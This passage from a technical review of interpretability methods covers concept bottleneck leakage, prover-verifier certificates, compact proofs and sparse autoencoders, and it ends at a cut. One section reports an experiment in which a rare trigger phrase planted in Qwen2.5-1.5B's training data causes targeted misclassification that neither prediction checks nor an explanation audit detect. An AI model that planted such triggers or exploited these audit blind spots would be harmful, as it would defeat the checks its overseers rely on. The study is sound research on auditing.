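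$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\}$$

Suppose the data contain equal numbers of sparrows, gulls, cats and otters. Gulls and otters have webbed feet, so wings and webbed feet are unrelated in these data. The model's score for webbed feet is exactly right, but its wing scores are 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. Each animal has a different wing score, so the wing score is enough to tell whether its feet are webbed. The wing score has 2 bits of entropy, the foot score has 1, and they share 1 bit, which gives a leakage of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

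Parisini and colleagues then compared two models that both got about 99% of concepts and 99% of answers right. On a score for how badly a model responds to corrected concepts, one had 0 and the other 0.30. Both leakage measures ranked the two models correctly. Across six versions of three synthetic datasets, the correlation with this score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage, 0.48 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage, and 0.27 to 0.82 for an earlier measure. Concepts-task leakage therefore accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of the variation in how models respond to corrections. It is a useful warning sign, but a low leakage score can't replace testing the model with corrected concepts.

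The same experiments identified several causes of leakage. It usually grew when the researchers removed about a third of the concepts or when the head was too simple for the task (a linear head on a nonlinear problem, for example). It fell as $\lambda$ increased, but never to zero. Leakage was also higher in models whose heads took logits rather than probabilities as input, even with strong concept supervision.

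In the sparrow and gull example, the concept loss pushes both wing scores towards 1, so training is unlikely to stop at 0.6. But it might stop at 0.98 for sparrows and 0.999 for gulls, where the average concept loss is only about 0.01. The corresponding logits are 3.9 and 6.9, which any linear head can separate.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a variable $z_j$ for making concept $c_j$ predictable, but not for dropping other information. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly. The task loss adds to the leakage because it rewards any extra information that helps with the answer.

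Their remedy is to add a third term to the training objective, which minimises

$$I(Z_j;\, X \mid C_j)$$

This is the information that $z_j$ still carries about the input once the true value of the concept is known. If it is zero, two pictures with the same label produce the same distribution of values for $z_j$. The quantity is hard to compute directly, so Almudévar and colleagues train a second component to predict $z_j$ from the concept label and penalise the mismatch. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty becomes a squared distance from a fixed target, which they set to 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. Sparrows at 3.9 and gulls at 6.9 would both be penalised, and only a shared value of 3 would avoid the penalty. The model also adds random noise to each $z_j$, which makes any small remaining difference harder to detect.

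Almudévar and colleagues tested these minimal concept bottleneck models by leaving some properties of the pictures out of the concept list. They then trained classifiers to predict the omitted properties, with and without access to the model's variables. For omitted properties relevant to the task, the table gives the share of uncertainty that the variables removed beyond what the true concepts explained. The minimal model shown is the one with the heaviest penalty.

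| Dataset | Leaked information, usual model | Leaked information, minimal model | Task accuracy, usual model | Task accuracy, minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The most striking result is from Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The usual model was right every time, so nearly all of its success came from information outside its named concepts. Its concept accuracy was also 100%, so an auditor who checked only that would have had no reason to suspect this.

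The remedy worked much less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where it removed only about a twentieth of the leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied data. A measured leakage of 0.0% also does not prove that nothing leaked, only that the classifiers they trained found nothing. Even small amounts of leakage can matter. With a lighter penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was 2.5% and accuracy was still 100%.

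Minimal models with a light or medium penalty also generally responded best to corrections, whereas correcting several concepts in the usual models could increase the error. On AwA2, where little information had leaked to begin with, all the methods did about equally well. A simpler alternative is to round the concept values, so that only yes-or-no values reach the head. Two earlier designs that do this also fell to between 24% and 30% accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D, because the head could no longer use the leaked information. Their variables still contained that information, but this matters less to an auditor who cares about what the model uses.

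### Irrelevant backgrounds and swapped detectors

A variable can pass the leakage tests and still respond to something other than its concept. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a hypothetical dataset in which wings always appear against a blue background. Even a wing detector trained only on concept labels might then rely on the blue. If its predictions match the labels exactly, both leakage scores are zero, because they compare predictions with labels without measuring what the predictions are based on.

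Researchers therefore ask whether a detector respects locality, meaning that its prediction for a concept depends on the relevant part of the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al., TMLR, 2025) examines this question. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the paper, summarises its finding in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). He says that models can fail to respect locality, without suggesting that all do. He also cites earlier work by Margeloiu and colleagues, who mapped which pixels influenced each concept and found that high concept accuracy does not guarantee reliance on the right features.

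Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. During training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and for the test they reshuffled the backgrounds. The models got about 7% of concepts wrong, roughly twice the error of bottleneck models trained on the original photographs, though the different training images make this comparison rough. A bird's beak does not change with the scenery, so the detectors had probably learned something about the backgrounds. Ordinary networks did worse at identifying species, with an error rate of 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept, which means the concept appears against several backgrounds during training.

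Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez test a different consequence of the names. If two models both have a variable called "has wings", the head of one should work with the detector of the other. They train several models independently, attach detector $b$ to head $a$, and measure the loss in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{b \to a} = \mathrm{Acc}_{a \to a} - \mathrm{Acc}_{b \to a}$$

Leaked information should be unusable after the swap, because each pair of detector and head learns its own code. A second bird model might give sparrows 0.9 and gulls 0.6. Its detector would be just as accurate on wings, but the first model's head, given those scores, would get every species wrong.

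On the bird dataset, with five jointly trained models and 20 mismatched pairs, the swap reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.49 percentage points. The detectors agreed on 95.7% of concepts. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, as the researchers gradually reduced the weight on the concept labels, the models' own accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but accuracy after swapping fell to chance. Training one detector with several heads at once, each of which leaves out a random part of the concepts, roughly doubled the swapped accuracy in the leaky models.

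The bird result is some evidence against private codes when concept supervision is strong. It is weaker evidence against shared mistakes, because all five detectors learned from the same pictures and labels. If blue backgrounds predict wings in the training data, every detector may learn to respond to blue, and swapping detectors will not hurt performance.

### Fewer active concepts and labels from a foundation model

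A person can't check a decision that draws on hundreds of concepts at once. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study models that switch on only a few concepts for each picture. Let $a$ be the list of concept scores for a picture and $z$ a list of gates, each of which is 0 or 1. The model's scores for the possible answers are then

$$\hat{y} = (z \cdot W)^{\top} a$$

where $W$ holds the weight of each concept for each answer. A gate of 0 removes a concept from the decision. The model computes the gates from a numerical summary of the picture, and learns them from the task loss and a penalty that favours few active concepts.

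Panousis and Marcos judge the models by sparsity (the share of inactive concepts), accuracy, and precision (the share of active concepts that match the human labels). Their combined measure, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low value on any one pulls down the whole score.

They also compared concept scores from a detector trained on human labels with scores from CLIP, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses) that rates how well a piece of text fits a picture. Using CLIP removes the need for labels, but it was poor at recognising the 312 bird attributes in this version of the dataset. A standard measure of detection is the probability that a picture with the attribute scores higher than one without it. This probability was 0.54 to 0.57 for CLIP and 0.86 to 0.88 for the trained detector, while guessing gives 0.5.

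The CLIP-based models nevertheless identified species about as well. The most accurate model that Panousis and Marcos report used CLIP scores and identified 83.2% of birds correctly. It had about 51 active concepts per picture, and only 15% of them matched the labels. In the two example photographs they show, about 9% of all attributes were true of the bird, so picking attributes at random would not have done much worse. The model with the highest Clarity used the trained detector and identified 77.5% of birds correctly. It had about 11 active concepts per picture, and 54% of them matched the labels.

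Sparsity helps in one respect, because precision generally rose as models used fewer concepts. But even in the best model, almost half of the active concepts contradicted the labels, though some of the labels may be wrong. The gates may also create a new route for leakage. The model computes them directly from the picture and learns them from the task. The choice of which concepts to switch on can therefore reveal the species even if the concept scores are close to noise. This would explain how a model with nearly random concepts can correctly name the species of five birds in six.

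The problem may be widespread among models that rely on foundation models for their concepts. According to Panousis and Marcos, Debole and colleagues (2026) found that such models systematically turn labelled concepts into features that help with the task but no longer match their names.

People seem to notice poor concepts. Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants the active concepts for 30 pictures and asked whether the model had classified each picture correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94), but tended to fall as accuracy rose. Participants were therefore judging whether the explanation looked right, which was a poor guide to whether these models had classified the pictures correctly.

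### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. He says real concept lists are nearly always incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without leakage therefore can't be accurate. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds. A hybrid model, whose head also takes 500 unnamed variables as input, identified 73.3%.

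He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. All the remainders together should contain whatever the true concepts leave out about the answer:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The second condition, localisation, is that $\bar{C}_i$ should contain everything about concept $i$ that helps to predict the answer. A correction then changes all the relevant information about the concept and nothing else. In the bird example, the model could output 1 for "has wings" on both birds and keep the difference between them in a separate, unnamed variable. Correcting the "has wings" value would then do no harm.

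To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's error after every concept has its true value:

$$L_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Hybrid models with this many unnamed variables normally don't respond to corrections when the concepts are incomplete. With the extra loss, the hybrid model became more accurate as he corrected more concepts, and it eventually surpassed the independent model with all its concepts corrected. Its concept predictions were almost as good (93.7% against 93.9% on the measure of detection above). The loss had a similar effect in several other kinds of leaky model, even in a network trained without a concept loss. Leakage therefore doesn't always prevent useful corrections. The correlations that Parisini and colleagues found for leakage scores came from models trained in the usual way, and might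 not hold for models trained to respond to corrections.

The claim that removing leakage lowers accuracy when concepts are missing also holds up. Almudévar and colleagues expect the same loss, but see it as a sign that the model has stopped relying on information outside the named concepts.

The dispute over interpretability is harder to settle. Espinosa Zarlenga says this criticism is unfalsifiable unless critics define interpretability, and he proposes his own test. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the hybrid model's head with those in the independent model's. On average, they had 4.3 in common, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points and 2.0 for a hybrid model without the extra loss. So the hybrid model gives the named concepts much the same priority as a model without leakage does. But the five largest weights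 do not measure the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, which must be large, since the hybrid model's accuracy at identifying birds is 26 percentage points higher.

An audit can test the critics' claim by checking whether the concept values determine the model's output. In a model that passes only yes-or-no concepts to its head, two pictures with the same concepts always get the same answer, but in the hybrid model they may not. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That is true if the explanation has to cover why a bird is a gull. But an auditor wants to know why the model answered "gull", and the concepts of a model without leakage explain that completely, even when the answer is wrong.

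The defence does support a weaker kind of audit. If the unnamed information is stored in separate variables and the head is linear, as in the hybrid model, an auditor can calculate how much of each score comes from named concepts and how much from the rest, as with the remainder in Steerling-8B. The audit still depends on localisation, which the extra loss encourages but doesn't guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising the loss satisfies the first condition, but the proof assumes that corrections are already localised. He expects localisation because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, but he presents this as a hypothesis.

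Leaked information can include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to predict the answer, and these may make a model unfair or unreliable on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but sets it aside because every neural network can learn shortcuts. That does little to help an auditor. If the insurer's letter-scoring model stored its preference for people with solicitors in an unnamed variable, the insurer would have the same problem, and the list of concepts would not show it.

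## Certificates for explanations made of a few concepts

If a model selects different concepts for each picture, the selection itself can reveal the answer, as the gates in Panousis and Marcos's models may do. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that makes it harder to convey the answer this way. The method is a prover-verifier game, in which one network offers evidence for an answer and another accepts or rejects it. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021. Turan and colleagues build on a variant called the Merlin-Arthur classifier, which Wäldchen and colleagues developed in 2024.

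A fixed concept extractor turns a picture into a list of concept scores. A network called Merlin reads the whole list and selects $m$ concepts. A second network, Arthur, receives only the scores of those concepts and predicts the class. A third network, Morgana, also reads the whole list, but selects $m$ concepts to make Arthur answer wrongly. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which network made the selection, and Arthur can abstain. After training, only Merlin and Arthur are used.

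Suppose all sparrows and gulls have legs and a tail. Without Morgana, Merlin could pass "has legs" for every sparrow and "has a tail" for every gull, and Arthur could learn this code and always answer correctly, even though both concepts are true of both birds. But Morgana can pass "has a tail" for a sparrow, and Arthur would then answer "gull". Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to abstain when the concepts are uninformative, and Merlin has to find concepts that distinguish the birds.

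Two measurements describe the outcome. If $S$ is Merlin's selection, $\hat{S}$ is Morgana's, $y$ is the right class and $\bot$ means that Arthur abstains, then

$$\text{completeness} = P[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = P[A(\hat{S}) \in \{y, \bot\}]$$

Completeness is Arthur's accuracy on Merlin's evidence. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an Arthur that always abstained would be perfectly sound. An earlier version of the game, in which the networks selected pixels, had 96.3% soundness on CIFAR100 but only 15.3% completeness.

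When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without any penalty for being misled, completeness stayed high but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. This shows that the adversary matters, but it doesn't prove that Merlin and Arthur had developed a code. Soundness could also have fallen because this training never rewarded Arthur for abstaining.

### The precision bound and its assumptions

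The certificate concerns Merlin's precision. Take a picture $x'$ and the concepts that Merlin selects from it. Of all the pictures with the same values for those concepts, some share belong to the same class as $x'$. Precision is the average of this share over all pictures. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for two classes,

$$\mathrm{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{q}{1 - \varepsilon_c + q/B}, \qquad q = \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

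Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the share of pictures that Arthur gets wrong when given Merlin's evidence, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the share on which Morgana makes Arthur name the wrong class. Each is measured on the class where it is higher. $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The proof also assumes that a picture fully determines its class.

The other two constants are harder to determine. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana finds a misleading concept, where one exists, with how often Merlin finds a convincing one. The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ is large if Merlin's concepts are spread thinly across one class but concentrated in a few members of the other.

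For example, suppose there are 100 gulls and 100 sparrows, and Merlin passes one concept per bird. All the sparrows have streaked backs and none of the gulls do, so Merlin passes "streaked back" for every sparrow. For gulls, it uses ten other concepts. Each gull has exactly one of these, and each concept occurs in ten gulls. Ten unusual sparrows have all ten concepts, and the other 90 have none. Arthur answers "gull" whenever it receives one of the ten.

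Arthur gets every bird right on Merlin's evidence, so $\varepsilon_c = 0$. Morgana can mislead it about only ten sparrows, so $\varepsilon_s = 0.1$. But each gull concept occurs on ten gulls and ten sparrows, which gives it a precision of 0.5. The streaked back has a precision of 1, so Merlin's average is 0.75. Each gull concept covers a tenth of the gulls that have any of the ten, but all of the sparrows that do, so $\kappa$ is 10. Morgana misses no opportunity and the classes are equal in size, so $\alpha$ and $B$ are both 1. The bound is therefore

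$$1 - 0 - \frac{10 \times 0.1}{1 + 10 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

This bound is correct but useless, because with two equal classes, concepts that carry no information also have a precision of 0.5. An auditor who assumed that $\kappa$ was 1 would have certified a precision of 0.91, when the true precision was 0.75. A weak Morgana causes the same problem. If it found a misleading concept for only one of the ten unusual sparrows, $\varepsilon_s$ would be 0.01 and $\alpha$ would be 0.1. The correct bound would still be 0.5, but an auditor who assumed that $\alpha$ was 1 would again get 0.91.

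Turan and colleagues acknowledge that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data. They give Merlin and Morgana the same architecture, which they regard as heuristic evidence that $\alpha$ is close to 1. They also say that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of active concepts per input, and suggest that selecting a fixed number of concepts would limit $\kappa$. But in the bird example Merlin selects one concept and $\kappa$ is 10, because Morgana can still choose any concept that a bird has.

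With more than two classes, the bound applies to each class against all the others and gives no direct guarantee about the final choice. Turan and colleagues use the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound for any of their models. They report completeness and soundness, but they measure soundness against the particular Morgana they trained, and a better adversary might lower it.

### Accuracy from 12 or 32 concepts

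The experiments used four datasets. One, CLEVR-Hans, contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with classes defined by rules such as "a small cube and a small metal sphere". For these scenes, the extractor produced 64 features without concept labels. The other three contain photographs, and COCOLogic combines photographs with logical rules about their contents. For the photographs, the concepts were 10,000 common words and phrases from web captions, and CLIP scored how well each one fitted each picture.

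| Dataset | Concepts passed | Completeness | Soundness | Linear concept bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 12 | 98.9% | 100.0% | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 12 | 97.9% | 100.0% | 89.1% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR100 | 32 | 83.3% | 99.99% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 32 | 67.0% | 99.9% | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 32 | 75.4% | 97.9% | 58.8% | 65.8% |

These are good results for so few concepts, but the ordinary networks in the last column don't have CLIP's scores, so comparing against them doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the number of concepts. A better baseline is Arthur with all 10,000 scores, which reached 86.0% on CIFAR100 and 77.1% on ImageNet. Passing only 32 concepts lowered accuracy by about 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively. With four concepts, few enough for a person to check at a glance, accuracy on ImageNet was 56.0%.

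The certificate takes the concept scores as given. Swapping the names "cube" and "sphere" throughout the extractor would not change completeness, soundness or any constant in the bound. Mislabelled concepts and concepts with leakage therefore pass. This is a practical concern with CLIP, which did barely better than guessing on the bird attributes that Panousis and Marcos tested.

The names can also be correct but explain little. Turan and colleagues did not remove class names from the vocabulary. For pictures of candles, the five concepts Merlin selected most often were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The researchers chose this class as an example of clearly meaningful concepts, and they say that interpretability varies across the 1,000 classes.

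The researchers also state that the guarantee is not causal. A concept has high precision if it occurs with the class in the data, whatever the reason. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, irrelevant attributes such as the colour grey predicted the class during training but not in the test. The Neural Concept Verifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% on pictures with the shortcut to 94.2% on pictures without it, a larger fall than for a nonlinear concept bottleneck model (98.7% to 95.0%). After the researchers added 105 training pictures without the shortcut, the gap shrank to 2.3 points, against 4.3 for the nonlinear model. The game can therefore help a model drop a shortcut, but only if some of the training data lack it.

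### Compact proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

A stricter kind of certificate doesn't depend on constants that nobody can measure. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each model is trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. The researchers trained 151 such models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

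The proposed explanation is that the attention head focuses on large numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the order of the four numbers hardly matters.

A proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, the number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Because running the program accounts for nearly all the work, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

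The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without using any explanation. This takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right when each smaller number appears as the only distraction, it is also right when several appear together, so the program only checks sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

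Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. For example, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. The best of these proofs takes about $2^{21}$ operations and proves 70.2%. Without a trick for adding up quantities that vary by different amounts, it proves only 34.9%, and some other variants prove almost nothing.

The bounds get looser because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose that 100 unexplained parts of a model each shift the score of the right answer up or down by 0.01, and that the right answer leads by 0.5. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1, so the model is almost always right. But if nobody can explain why they cancel, the proof must allow for a total of 1, so it can't show that the model is ever right.

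Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores. One pattern, the preference for larger numbers, was about 620 times stronger than the next, so ignoring everything else in the finished scores would cause little error. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately to save computation, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

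An advantage of this method over the precision bound is that a bad explanation can make the proven figure uselessly low, but never false. However, a high figure supports the explanation only if the proof is also short, because checking every input gives a perfect figure with no explanation. The link between faithfulness and tightness was only moderate. Among proofs that rely on the attention scores following a single pattern, how closely a model's scores followed it accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

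The proof covers the whole route from input to answer, while the exact split in Steerling-8B covers only the last step. But scale is a serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers because these were the longest they could check exhaustively, and they tested another 604 models on sequences of various lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and presents compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network's mechanism. This potential scope is not evidence that anyone can prove useful bounds for a large language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which might scale better but would no longer produce a proof.

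### Whether certified predictions can replace certified explanations

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, present a theorem against certifying only a model's predictions, which is tempting because explanations are so hard to certify. They call a certificate "prediction-side" if, like accuracy or calibration, it depends only on the inputs, right answers and model outputs in the data used for certification.

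The proof constructs two models that no such certificate can tell apart. Suppose the insurer's model scores letters with $3d + 2r$. A second model uses $3d + 2r + 8v$, where $v$ is 1 if a letter contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. If none of the test letters contains the phrase, the two models give identical scores on all of them. Once claimants start using the phrase, the second model goes wrong. The explanation certificate compares how sensitive a model is to each input variable with a trusted reference:

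$$F(f) = 1 - D(\varphi_f, \varphi_0)$$

$\varphi_f$ lists the model's average sensitivities, $\varphi_0$ is the reference list and $D$ is the distance between them. A numerical check included an extra variable that was always zero in the test data. The original and altered models were both 82.4% accurate. When that variable became active, the altered model's accuracy fell to 40.9%. Its fidelity $F$ was 0.19, compared with 1 for the original.

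The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that Shakhovska and colleagues draw from it. They say that any test that detects the problem better than chance must read the model's structure, so nobody can certify a model against such failures before deployment without access to its internals. But an auditor could submit the same letter with and without the phrase and see the score rise by 8, without looking at the weights. The proof excludes this test only because it limits prediction-side certificates to the original test data. The theorem therefore separates inputs that an auditor has tried from inputs that nobody has tried, rather than behaviour from structure.

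Access to the weights can still help a lot. An auditor who has to guess the phrase may never find it, whereas the weights of a linear model show the 8 immediately. But in the theorem, the explanation certificate also uses more information than a prediction-side test, namely a reference profile from a trusted model and reference inputs that cover every variable, including $v$. A prediction-side test could find the difference too if it had the trusted model's outputs on those inputs.

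An experiment with a language model supports this reading. Shakhovska and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare trigger phrase in some of the training messages from one class. When 20% of that class's training messages contained the phrase, adding it to messages from the other class made the model misclassify 99% of them. Checks of the model's predictions on clean messages, which didn't contain the trigger, showed nothing unusual. The explanation audit, which estimated how much each word contributed to the model's answers on clean messages, also missed the trigger. The researchers report the audit's failure as a boundary case.

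They had more success with a linear model that they attacked in a similar way. As they planted the phrase in more messages, the share of messages that an attacker could get misclassified rose from 28% to 88%. The drift in the explanation ($1 - F$) rose with it, from 0.10 to 0.18, while the prediction-side checks gave no warning. But Shakhovska and colleagues set their certificate's limit at 0.20, so even the most heavily compromised model would have passed.

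The Neural Concept Verifier has the same weakness, although it certifies explanations. A concept that never appears in the test data could change Arthur's answer in deployment without affecting the measured completeness or soundness. The compact proofs do better because they cover every possible input to a very small model. But with a proven accuracy of 95.3%, the model could still fail on nearly 790,000 sequences, and a planted trigger could be among them.

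## Sparse autoencoders and whether their features are unique

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are far too large for compact proofs. Nobody has to list the concepts beforehand, because an SAE learns its dictionary of features during training. But a second training run might produce a different dictionary, which would give an auditor two accounts of the same model.

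### From an activation to a few dictionary entries

An SAE reads one activation vector $x$ at a time and tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

The encoder subtracts a learned constant $b$ from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$, which gives one score for each dictionary entry. A sparsity rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The resulting list of coefficients, $z$, is the activation's code (a different sense of the word from the codes in a codebook). The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its entry's direction, a column of $D$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

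The older sparsity rule is a ReLU combined with a penalty on the coefficients. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of activity. Every entry has length 1, since the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by using longer directions and smaller coefficients. The newer TopK rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and drops the penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. Neither version uses labels. Researchers name the entries afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which they are active.

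Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 entries on activations of 768 numbers from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The dictionary has more entries than the activations have dimensions because, under the superposition hypothesis, the model may store thousands of features in those 768 dimensions, too many for a dictionary of 768 entries. If all 4,096 entries could be active at once, an SAE could copy any activation exactly, and training would not favor meaningful directions. Nelson and colleagues allowed only 40 entries to be active at once, and this limit is the bottleneck.

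### How sparsity can prefer the wrong concepts

Suppose that a model's activations describe objects. A quarter of the objects are red only, a quarter are square only, and half are both. Red is the direction $(1, 0)$ and square is $(0, 1)$, so the activation for a red square is $(1, 1)$. Leave $b$ at zero for now. With one entry for red and one for square, the average sum of the coefficients is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$$

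Now add a third entry of length 1 that points diagonally between the other two. It can rebuild a red square alone, with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the average becomes

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.41 \approx 1.21$$

Both dictionaries rebuild every object perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is lower for the one with an entry for "red square". That entry is not one of the two factors that generated the data. A TopK rule with $k = 1$ also favours this dictionary, because neither of the two original entries can rebuild a red square alone.

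*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes the general case that if a dictionary can grow without limit, there is an optimal solution with a separate entry for each input. This is because when an input activates two entries with different directions, a single entry aligned with the input could replace them with less total activity. The general argument for narrow channels still counts against an entry for "lipstick or wild boar", but it doesn't rule out merging concepts that often occur together into one entry.

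The merged entry also narrows the "red" entry, which is now active only on red objects that are not square, a third of all red objects. An auditor who switched off the "red" entry to test whether the model uses colour would leave the colour of every red square untouched.

The result changes again if the SAE learns $b$. Dorrell shows that when reconstruction must be perfect, the best $b$ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. In this example, that point is the red square. The SAE then needs only two entries, which mean "not red" and "not square", and the average sum falls to 0.5. These meanings are clear enough, but half of all objects have no active entries.

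### Classical conditions for a unique code

Data alone can't determine which concepts produced it. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that generate a network's activations. In their example, half of the observed activations are $u$ and half are $v$. One explanation has two concepts, each present half the time, with one always producing $u$ and the other always producing $v$. In another explanation, concept $a$ is present three-quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two cases out of three, while concept $b$ always produces $v$. Both fit the data exactly. But when the activation is $v$, the first explanation identifies the concept with certainty, while the second gives even odds between $a$ and $b$. Guaranteeing uniqueness therefore requires assumptions about how concepts are distributed and how they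 turn into activations. Their main theorem reduces the search for such guarantees to finding the intersection of two sets of transformations.

The usual assumption for sparse dictionaries is the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most $k$ active entries never produce the same activation. The dictionary of red, square and red square satisfies this condition at $k = 1$ but fails it at $k = 2$, because a red square then has two codes, one using the red and square entries and the other using the merged entry.

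Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a classical theorem that builds on this. Take two dictionaries of $K$ entries that both satisfy the spark condition, and suppose that both rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, with at most $k$ active entries each time. The dictionaries must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries. The set of activations in the theorem contains

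$$k \binom{K}{k}^2$$

examples. For an SAE with 4,096 entries, of which 40 may be active, that is more than $10^{194}$. Nelson and colleagues trained theirs on 512 million. The theorem doesn't say that smaller samples must fail, but it offers no guarantee for any sample that a person could collect.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions because it fixes the number of active entries and reduces the reconstruction error. They tested this with artificial data made from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. Their score pairs the learned entries one-to-one with the true ones and averages the absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same or opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and SAEs with the older penalty scored 0.63. The score of 0.63 is close to chance, since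 a random direction in eight dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.68 to the nearest of 16 others. The TopK result is a success, and it used only 50,000 examples, whereas the theorem's set would contain 940,800. However, the researchers gave the SAE the correct number of entries and $k$.

### The same dictionary with different codes

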